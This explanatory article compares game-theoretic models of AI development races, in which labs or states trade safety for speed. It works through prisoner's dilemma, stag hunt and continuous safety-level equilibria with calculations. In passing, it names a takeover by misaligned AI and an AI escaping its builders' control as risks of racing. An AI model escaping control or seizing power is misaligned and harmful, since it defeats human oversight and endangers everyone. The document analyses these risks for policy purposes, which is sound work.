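# AI race models with continuous safety choices compared with cooperate-or-defect models

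## What is an AI race model, and which ideas does it rest on?

An AI race model is a mathematical description of developers, either companies or states, who compete to build a powerful AI system first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers use these models to work out how much safety the competitors will give up, and what might lead them to give up less. The models belong to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

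In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for "pacing", by which he means progress at a rate that safety work can keep up with, rather than a halt to training. His plan has three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to on its own; common limits on speed, which require coordination among companies; and a global arrangement, which requires governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within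 a day, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

Commentators have used a term from game theory to explain why slowing down takes a plan even when so many want it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the difficulty "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and Martin likewise wrote of "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". Researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND also used the phrase in the title of their report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

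Calling AI competition a prisoner's dilemma implies more than that competition is dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by racing even when it is certain that its rivals will hold back. The game also has only two moves, while a real lab can choose how careful to be, including how long to delay its work. For example, Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

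### The parts of a race model

A race model specifies the players, what each can choose, how their choices affect who wins and the chance of disaster, and what each outcome is worth to each player. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. It builds on a 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*, whose vocabulary many later models share.

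Each player begins with a capability, x. This is how fast it could develop the technology if it spent nothing on safety, and it reflects the talent, money and other resources the player already has. The player then chooses a safety level, s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Subtracting safety from capability gives its performance in the race:

k = x − s

Better performance gives a lab a better chance of winning. In the basic version, only the winner uses its technology. If the winner's safety level is s, all goes well with probability s, and a disaster harms both winner and loser with probability 1 − s. A higher safety level slows a lab down but makes disaster less likely if that lab wins.

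The payoffs run from 1 for winning safely to 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the loser receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a lab does not mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe; at e = 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a catastrophe. Putting the pieces together, the expected payoff of lab i against a single rival j is

s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − e) × s_j × P(j wins).

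Suppose two equally capable labs both choose a safety level of 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. Each wins half the time, so each expects 0.9 × 0.5 from its own victories and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 from the other lab's, for a total payoff of 0.675.

Safety work slows development because testing takes time, and researchers who look for faults in a system are not making it more powerful. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay to allow more calculations and tests. The calculations made the danger look improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Development took priority over safety partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got.

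The formula subtracts one unit of performance for every unit of safety. This exact trade-off is a simplification, and it is harder to defend than the general claim that safety reduces performance somewhat. How much the subtraction matters depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they range from 0 to 10, a lab that drops every precaution improves its performance by only a tenth of that range. If they range from 0 to 1, dropping every precaution can bring the weakest lab level with a fully cautious leader.

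An AI race model is binary if each lab can only be safe or unsafe, and continuous if a lab can choose its safety level, spending share or speed from a range. The equations alone do not always show which kind a paper uses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and lets safety take any value from 0 to 1. But its analysis sets safety at 0.85 for any country that races and at 1 for any country that accepts a moratorium, so in effect the countries have two choices.

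### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can do better by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is a player's best response to everything the others might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story behind the game's name, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. Confessing is the dominant strategy because each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. The table below shows the same structure with labs in place of robbers.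 The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff, the second is lab B's, and only the ranking of each lab's payoffs matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A is unsafe** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by cutting corners and 2 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by cutting corners and 0 by being careful. Cutting corners is therefore the dominant strategy for A and, by symmetry, for B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by being careful. Assurances do not help by themselves, because a lab that fully trusts its rival to be careful still does better by cutting corners.

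Changing the order of the payoffs produces a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can hunt alone and be fairly sure of a hare.

| Stag hunt | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is unsafe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now each lab does best by matching its rival's choice. There are two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both labs are safe and one where both are unsafe, and both labs prefer the safe one. But a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects a payoff of 2 from being safe and 3 from being unsafe. Fear of an unsafe rival is therefore enough to make both labs unsafe, even though neither would gain from being unsafe against a safe rival.

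People disagree about which payoff table fits AI. A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt if the players think losing control of the AI is likely enough or bad enough, because building it alone is then worse than nobody building it. This matters in practice because labs or governments that can verify one another's restraint have no further reason to break it in a stag hunt, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they also need some penalty.

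In both tables, each player has only two moves. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma with two moves, defection is dominant exactly when mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With three or more moves, mutual defection can be the only equilibrium even when no move is dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which players may cooperate, defect or do neither, and mutual defection still leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation would. A continuous race can therefore have the same bad outcome as a prisoner's dilemma even if no single safety level is best against everything a rival might do.

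When safety can take any value, a lab's best response is a curve showing which level serves the lab best for each level its rival might pick. The economists Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer supplied the terms for the curve's slope in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), a study of firms that compete in more than one market. Firms' choices are strategic complements if aggressive play by one firm raises what its competitors stand to gain from a little more aggression of their own, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. Prices are often strategic complements, because one shop's price cut makes a cut more attractive to the shop next door.

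Safety levels are strategic complements when a lab's best response to more safety from its rival is more safety of its own, and its best response to less is less. In the stag hunt, a player's best response is to match the rival's move, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is to defect whatever the rival does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a similar effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His example depends on talented people rewarding good conduct, however, and the basic race model does not include recruits. Whether safety levels are complements in a given model depends on its payoffs.

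### From performance to the chance of winning

One part is still missing, the rule that turns performance into a chance of winning. Economists call it a contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list tournaments, lobbying, armed conflict and sports among its uses. The simplest rule gives victory to whoever performs best, however narrow the lead. Research seldom works so neatly, and a weaker team sometimes stumbles on the answer first. Many race models allow for this with the logistic form, in which lab i wins with probability

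P(i wins) = exp(m k_i) / Σ_j exp(m k_j).

The sum runs over all the labs, including lab i, and exp is the exponential function. The nonnegative number m is the decisiveness of the race.

If two labs each have a capability of 1 and choose safety levels of 0.9 and 0.8, their performances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the less careful lab leads by 0.1. With m = 1, that lead gives it a 52 per cent chance of winning. With m = 10 the chance is 73 per cent, and with m = 50 it is above 99 per cent. At m = 0 performance would make no difference, and as m grows without limit the rule approaches one in which the best performer always wins.

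Decisiveness is low for a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was hard to tell how much extra effort would advance a programme. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Nobody can directly measure m for AI, so modellers have to assume a value or try a range of them.

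The logistic form also assumes that the contestants' chances of winning depend only on the difference between their efforts. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasted rules of this kind with rules based on the ratio of efforts. Under a ratio rule, efforts of 2 against 1 give the same chances as 200 against 100, whereas under the logistic rule, 0.2 against 0.1 gives the same chances as 5.2 against 5.1. The logistic rule is also convenient because it still works when capability minus safety is negative, where a ratio would not give a meaningful probability.

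In the earlier example, two labs with a safety level of 0.9 and enmity of 0.5 each expect a payoff of 0.675. Under this rule with m set to 10, if one lab cuts its safety to 0.8, its expected payoff rises to about 0.71, its rival's falls to about 0.53, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to about 17 per cent. So 0.9 is not a best response to 0.9, and both labs choosing 0.9 is not an equilibrium.

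### Two meanings of partial cooperation

Such a lab may stop cutting safety before it reaches zero. Each cut raises its chance of winning but also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Winning also becomes worth less as safety falls, because a winner with hardly any precautions will most likely cause a catastrophe. The gains and losses may balance at an intermediate safety level, such as 0.6. If two labs both choose 0.6, each is doing what is best for itself in a race that is run once. This is the one-shot equilibrium, although from outside it could look like a compromise.

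Suppose the same two labs hold their safety at 0.8. Either could gain by lowering its safety towards 0.6 while the other stayed at 0.8, but each holds back because it expects the other to notice and respond, or because an enforceable agreement binds them. This is partial cooperation in the strict sense, meaning safety above the one-shot equilibrium but below the level that would be best for the labs jointly. It requires something beyond a single simultaneous choice, such as repeated interaction in which each lab can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. In 1950, two researchers at RAND had colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the players did not always defect. Nash pointed out that repeated play differs from a single game, so the result did not show that defection is irrational in a game played once.

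Even when safety choices are strategic complements, a one-shot equilibrium is still different from partial cooperation. Strategic complements means that a lab's best response moves in the same direction as its rival's safety, which can be true even in a race where labs never get to respond to each other's cuts. To tell the two situations apart, we would need to know what a lab would gain from a safety cut that its rivals can't see. It would gain nothing at a one-shot equilibrium, but under partial cooperation it would gain until someone found out. We can't tell which situation holds from a lab's safety budget or the number of weeks it spends on testing.

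## What do models with only two choices, safe or unsafe, predict?

A model with only two choices can predict whether labs will be safe or unsafe, but it can't represent a lab that settles at a safety level of 0.6 or 0.8. It nearly always predicts a threshold. Labs race while disaster is unlikely or would do little harm, and safe conduct becomes possible once disaster is likely or harmful enough. The position of the threshold depends on assumptions that differ considerably between models.

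### Developers who copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divide a race into rounds, each one step of development. In every round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a cost c and advances at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, v. Two developers share a market benefit b in each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger final prize, B. If they finish together, they split it.

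Unsafe play carries two risks. Someone may discover it, in which case the developer earns nothing that round. The developer may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that is unsafe in every round suffers the setback with probability p, and one that is unsafe in half the rounds suffers it with probability p/2. In the basic version the setback hurts only the developer that caused it, unlike the shared disaster in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

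The developers do not work out best responses. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. They imagine a population of 100 developers who race in pairs, each following one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe explain themselves. Conditionally Safe starts safe and then repeats whatever its opponent did in the previous round. Now and then a developer compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

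1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The number β sets how much copying depends on success. At β = 0, one developer copies another half the time, whatever the two earn. At 0.1, the value Han and colleagues mostly use, a developer earning 50 copies one earning 60 about 73 per cent of the time. Developers also try a different strategy at random on rare occasions, and the calculation gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

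In a large population, risk dominance determines which of two strategies has the advantage. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than the alternative when half of the opponents use each one. A stag hunter makes the same comparison when he thinks the other hunter is equally likely to stay or leave.

Suppose the race is short, so that the final prize dwarfs the benefits of each round. Let R be the final prize divided by the number of rounds that a safe developer needs. A developer's average payoff per round is then approximately:

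| Developer's own play | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | R/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p) × v × R | (1 − p) × v × R/2 |

The speed v appears in the bottom row because an unsafe developer collects the prize sooner. Comparing the two cells in which both developers do the same thing shows that all-safe is better for them than all-unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/v.

Adding up each row, as the test of risk dominance requires, shows that safe play spreads when

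p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe play takes over.

In a race of 100 rounds with a final prize of 10,000 (so R is 100) and a setback risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn about 50 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 30 each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe one earns about 60 and the safe one almost nothing. (Including the small benefits of each round changes these figures by less than 2.) These payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the population ends up unsafe.

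The dilemma zone extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. If the setback risk is 0.7, a single unsafe developer in a safe population earns 45, less than the 50 it would earn by staying safe. The game is then a stag hunt, and everyone being safe is a Nash equilibrium. Unsafe play still spreads, because against an even mix of opponents it earns about 34 on average, while safe play earns 25. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a risk of 0.67, but unsafe play earns more against an even mix until the risk reaches 0.78.

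Conditionally Safe developers don't change the thresholds in a short race, although retaliation like theirs protects cooperation in many repeated games. They retaliate a round late, and by then the unsafe rival has a lead that wins it the whole prize. Making the setback hurt the rival too doesn't change the thresholds either, because a safe developer that has lost a short race has little left to lose. Adding competitors makes the problem worse. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33.

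In a very long race, the final prize hardly counts and developers earn mainly from the benefits of each round. Speed then matters much less than the chance of detection, and the dilemma can reverse, so that developers choose safety even when they would all earn more by being unsafe. If the safety cost is 1, the market benefit is 4, and others discover unsafe work half the time, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 1.5 × (1 − p) each. They would do better unsafe whenever the risk p is below a third, yet Always Safe spreads at any level of risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such a case. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and bystanders even in the version with shared risk, so the advice holds only for setbacks that harm just the industry itself.

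In a fully mixed population, any developer may race against any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed Always Safe and Always Unsafe developers on networks, where each races only against its neighbours. On a square grid, the dilemma zone hardly moved. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe play became considerably rarer in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore concentrate on the well-connected minority. This finding is more relevant to an industry of hundreds of firms than to the frontier labs, which are few and nearly all compete with one another. The labs are closer to a fully mixed population, where the dilemma remains.

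Researchers have since tested versions of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and on language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

### When the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Han and colleagues need a very high setback risk of 0.78 partly because the worst outcome for a developer in their model is ending up with nothing. If the harm from a disaster far exceeds the value of the prize, a much smaller risk is enough. The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates how small that risk can be. It responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for advanced AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

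Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. A side that builds alone is sure to get there first, and if both build, each has an even chance. The first AI escapes control with probability q, which costs both sides D. Otherwise the winner gains a prize W and the loser loses the same amount. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Side A's expected payoffs are:

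| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **A builds** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

In the bottom right cell the prize drops out, because A is as likely to lose W as to gain it.

If B builds, A does better to build as well. The danger qD is there either way, and by building A avoids an expected loss of (1 − q)W. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing too, so it gains from building only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. Rearranged, this is

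q < W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of disaster is below a threshold, and a stag hunt when it is above. Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because it compares building alone with a mutual pause, and A does not lose to B in either case. But the harm from losing does affect how confident A must be that B will pause. On the essay's payoffs, pausing is better for A only if the probability it assigns to B pausing exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD). With D at nine times W, A must be at least 90 per cent confident if q is 11 per cent, but only 44 per cent confident if q is 20 per cent. If losing were three times as bad as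 winning is good, the 44 per cent would rise to 62. So an agreement becomes possible at the threshold, but when q is only just above it, a small doubt about B is enough to make A build.

The weakest input is the ratio of D to W. The essay treats nine as a conservative figure, since disaster would mean at least a complete loss of human control. One commenter replied that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom if the winner's values then shape the whole future. The two sides may also disagree about the risk, q. Suppose both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but A puts the risk at 2 per cent and B puts it at 20. A then does best to build whatever B does. A's optimism is enough to start a race, because B does best to build as well, even though B would gladly join a mutual pause.

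The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Its author notes in the comments that if the loser's AI could cause one too, and the risk were high enough, pausing might become the best choice whatever the other side did.

### How much trust restraint requires

People who favour racing seldom give payoffs, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the ranking these people hold as 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject. They think racing raises several separate risks, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war, and they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but point out that a state's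 own conduct affects whether its opponent races.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its builder's survival if it escaped control, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

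States may still race because of what they expect each other to do. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. An assurance that lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

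Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They therefore conclude that verification can be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. They also argue that other states could easily observe the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, though they concede that spreading training over many sites or using more efficient algorithms would make the project harder to detect.

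The 11 per cent threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. That is only 1 point worse than a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that losing means being at an adversary's mercy. If the 0 becomes −20 and everything else stays the same, a state needs to be more than 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium and the better one for both states, but verification would have to be much better than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

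### Racing or pausing between unequal states

So far the two sides have been evenly matched, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets one of them lead. It keeps the safety levels and enmity from Armstrong and colleagues' model, decides the winner by the logistic rule, and adds a disaster cost, C, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Racing at a safety level of 0.85 carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, a figure that comes from surveys of experts. Their answers vary widely with the question, and the median for human extinction alone is often around 5 per cent.

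The paper justifies the binary choice as a way "to reflect how governments actually decide", which is either to pause completely or to race. Depending on the disaster cost and the gap in capability, the game then falls into one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
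| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

For two equal states with the highest enmity and a decisiveness of 10, the paper's formulas put the boundaries at disaster costs of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two values, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Lower enmity favours restraint, as does lower decisiveness, which gives luck a larger role. Either cutting enmity to 0.7 or halving the decisiveness reduces the lower boundary to about 0.8.

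Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, occurs only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states followed the same policy, and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader does best to pause even if the laggard races, although its chance of winning then falls to 67 per cent, because racing would risk causing a disaster in the many cases where it wins. The laggard does best to race against a paused leader, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, which outweighs the added danger. Neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt has an equilibrium like this, in which the other state does not follow when the leader pauses.

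When both states "pause" in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize, but with full precautions. In the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, a mutual pause means that nobody builds anything. The model's boundaries therefore show when a government would accept slower and perfectly safe development, and are less informative about when it would give up the technology. The boundaries also depend on the safety level the model assigns to racing. If that level were 0.95 rather than 0.85, the lower boundary for equal states would be about 2.9 instead of 1.6.

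The paper attributes the worlds of Trust and Subversion to two departures from the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It makes the safety choice discrete, which it calls more realistic, and it allows the cost of a disaster, C, to exceed the value of winning. Its formulas suggest that the disaster cost is not essential. With C set to 0, as in the older model, equal states with an enmity of 0.3 are still in the world of Trust, and a state with a 90 per cent lead and an enmity of 0.4 still faces Subversion. The remaining possible sources are the two-level choice and the element of luck, and distinguishing between them requires a model with intermediate safety levels. The paper proposes adding a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, but predicts that it would be rational only under very specific conditions.

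### The case for two choices

A binary model shows exactly where a disagreement lies. Han and colleagues put the switch to safe play at a risk of 78 per cent, while the essay on the prisoner's dilemma puts the possibility of agreement at 10 per cent or lower, and a reader can trace much of the gap to one assumption, the cost of a disaster. Abraham and colleagues offer another threshold of this sort. In their RAND model two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

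(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

A and B are the payoffs for arriving first and second, x is the chance that a country on the baseline programme beats one that accelerates, and c is the shared cost of acceleration. If arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second and x is 0.3, acceleration is dominant when c is below 2. Above 2, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. The formula implies that a government could encourage restraint by sharing the benefits of AI, which brings A and B closer together, or by convincing its rival that acceleration is more dangerous (a higher c) than it thought. Few continuous models yield conditions this easy to check by hand.

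Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether a government signs a treaty or a legislature passes a ban. An agreement may need a clear line even where the conduct is a matter of degree, because inspectors can tell whether a forbidden data centre exists far more easily than whether a lab's level of precaution is 0.8 or 0.85. Two choices are a reasonable description of what each state decides about a prohibition on superintelligence, such as the one Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

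Binary models work less well for a lab that keeps developing and must decide how much testing to do first. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, falls between a pause and an all-out race, but a binary model can only represent it as one or the other.

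## What changes when safety can take any value in between?

Many of a lab's decisions are matters of degree. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model in which each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the baseline, 50 per cent goes to this research, 5 per cent to safety, and the rest to customers. Allowing such choices can change a model's conclusions as well as its precision. A lab that would never give up all its precautions may still give up a few, and its rival may then do the same.

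### A worked example

The example below is an original illustration, not a published result. It borrows its rules from Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Two labs have the same capability, decisiveness m is 4, and enmity e is 1. A safe win is worth 1, while a disaster and a loss are both worth 0. Under the logistic rule, a lab that chooses safety level s against a rival at level t expects

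s × P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(4(s − t))).

If both labs take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one lab cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to 51 per cent and it expects 0.99 × 0.51, or about 0.505, so it gains from the cut. But if both labs are at 0.5 and one cuts its safety to 0.49, it expects 0.49 × 0.51, slightly less than the 0.25 it expected before. Both cuts raise the chance of winning by one percentage point, but winning is worth only half as much at 0.5 as at full safety.

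To find where cuts stop paying, consider a very small increase in safety, d. It makes the lab's victories safer, which adds d × P to its payoff. It also lowers the chance of winning by d × m × P × (1 − P), and each lost victory costs the lab s. The gain and the loss are equal when

m × s × (1 − P) = 1.

Equally capable labs with the same safety level each win half the time, so P is 1/2 and s is 2/m, which is 0.5 here. If enmity is below 1, losing to a safe rival is not a total loss. At equal safety levels, a lost victory then costs e × s, and the equilibrium is

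s* = 2/(e m).

If the formula gives more than 1, the labs take full precautions. In the example, halving enmity to 0.5 would be enough for that.

The best responses show why the labs do not both choose full safety. If its rival chooses full safety (1), a lab does best at 0.80. The best response to 0.80 is 0.67, the best response to 0.67 is 0.59, and the sequence continues through 0.55 and 0.52 towards 0.5. The labs choose once, at the same time, but each can work through this sequence beforehand by reasoning about what the other will do.

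Best responses also approach 0.5 from below. The best response to a rival that takes no precautions is 0.32, the best response to 0.32 is 0.42, and the next two steps give 0.46 and 0.48. So a lab has no reason to choose a level below 0.32 or above 0.80, whatever it expects its rival to do. If it knows that its rival has worked this out too, it can narrow the range to 0.42 to 0.67, and further rounds of the same reasoning leave only 0.5.

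At the equilibrium safety level of 0.5, each lab expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both chose full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Like mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma, this outcome is bad for both labs, but no safety level is dominant, because a lab's best response ranges from 0.32 to 0.80 depending on its rival's choice. Safety levels here are strategic complements, so a lab raises its own when its rival does, but by less, and near the equilibrium by only about half as much. A race between two equal labs could have several symmetric equilibria only if the best response were steeper, so that a lab could raise its safety by as much as its rival did.

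### What counts as unsafe

Suppose the same labs can choose only full safety or one lower level, a. Nothing else about the race changes. The table gives a lab's expected payoff for three values of a.

| Lower level, a | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | Safety dominates |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.25 | Stag hunt |
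| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If "unsafe" means no precautions at all, an unsafe lab gains nothing by winning, because its AI is certain to cause a disaster. Being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At a safety level of a = 0.5, an unsafe lab beats a safe one 88 per cent of the time, but half of its wins end in disaster, so it does better by matching a safe rival. At a = 0.8, it wins 69 per cent of the time and keeps most of the value of winning, so this is the only one of the three levels at which a lab does better by being unsafe when its rival is sure to be safe.

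The game changes from dominant safety to a stag hunt when a is about 0.04, and from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when a is about 0.60. A modeller's choice of value for the lower level therefore determines which game results. This may account for some of the disagreement over which game describes AI. Two people could hold the same beliefs about risk and enmity and still draw different payoff tables, if one pictures a rival abandoning its precautions and the other pictures it skipping a round of tests.

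Neither table with an unsafe equilibrium gives the full answer. With a = 0.8, both labs end up at 0.8, although each would choose 0.67 against a rival at 0.8 if it could. With a = 0.5, the labs can reach the right equilibrium, but there is also a second one at full safety. This second equilibrium exists only because labs in the model can't make small cuts. A lab facing a fully safe rival would lose by dropping to 0.5 but gain by dropping to 0.80.

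Adding a few more levels does not necessarily solve this. If the labs can choose among eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are still two equilibria, one at 0.5 and one at 0.6. Two labs at 0.6 expect 0.300 each, and one that dropped to 0.5 would get 0.299, so a step of 0.1 is too large to be worth taking.

### The cost of a disaster

So far, a disaster has been no worse for a lab than losing. With the disaster cost C from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which both sides bear, a lab that chooses s against a rival at t expects

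P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [(1 − e)t − (1 − t)C].

Collecting the terms gives

(1 + C) × {P × s + (1 − P) × [1 − e/(1 + C)] × t} − C.

Multiplying every payoff by 1 + C and subtracting C has no effect on which choice is best. What remains inside the curly brackets is the original payoff, with e/(1 + C) in place of enmity. A disaster cost of 1 therefore affects the labs' choices exactly as halving their enmity would. As disaster becomes worse, a lab cares more about whether the winner is careful and relatively less about who the winner is. The equilibrium for two equal labs becomes

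s* = 2(1 + C)/(e m),

again with a maximum of 1.

In the worked example, safety rises steadily from 0.5 when C is 0 to 1 when C is 1. The next table compares this with a model in which the same labs can choose only 1 or 0.8.

| Disaster cost, C | Two levels, 1 and 0.8 | Any level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both at 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | Both at 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | Both at 1 or both at 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Both at 1 or both at 0.8 | 1 |
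| 1.5 | Both at 1 | 1 |

With only two safety levels, the unsafe equilibrium is the only one until the disaster cost reaches about 0.38, when full safety also becomes an equilibrium. The unsafe equilibrium disappears at a cost of about 1.45. A policy that raised labs' estimate of the disaster cost from 0 to 0.25 would therefore have no effect in this model, but if labs could choose any safety level, it would reduce the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent.

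At C = 0.5, the two-level game is a stag hunt. A lab facing a fully safe rival gets 0.50 by staying fully safe and 0.48 by dropping to a safety level of 0.8, so it stays. But if it could drop to 0.92, it would get 0.51. Its rival would then have a reason to go slightly lower, and neither lab would want to change its level only when both were at 0.75. In this range, the two-level model suggests that labs will stay fully safe if they trust each other to do so, but with a free choice of level, a lab that trusted its rival completely would still cut safety a little.

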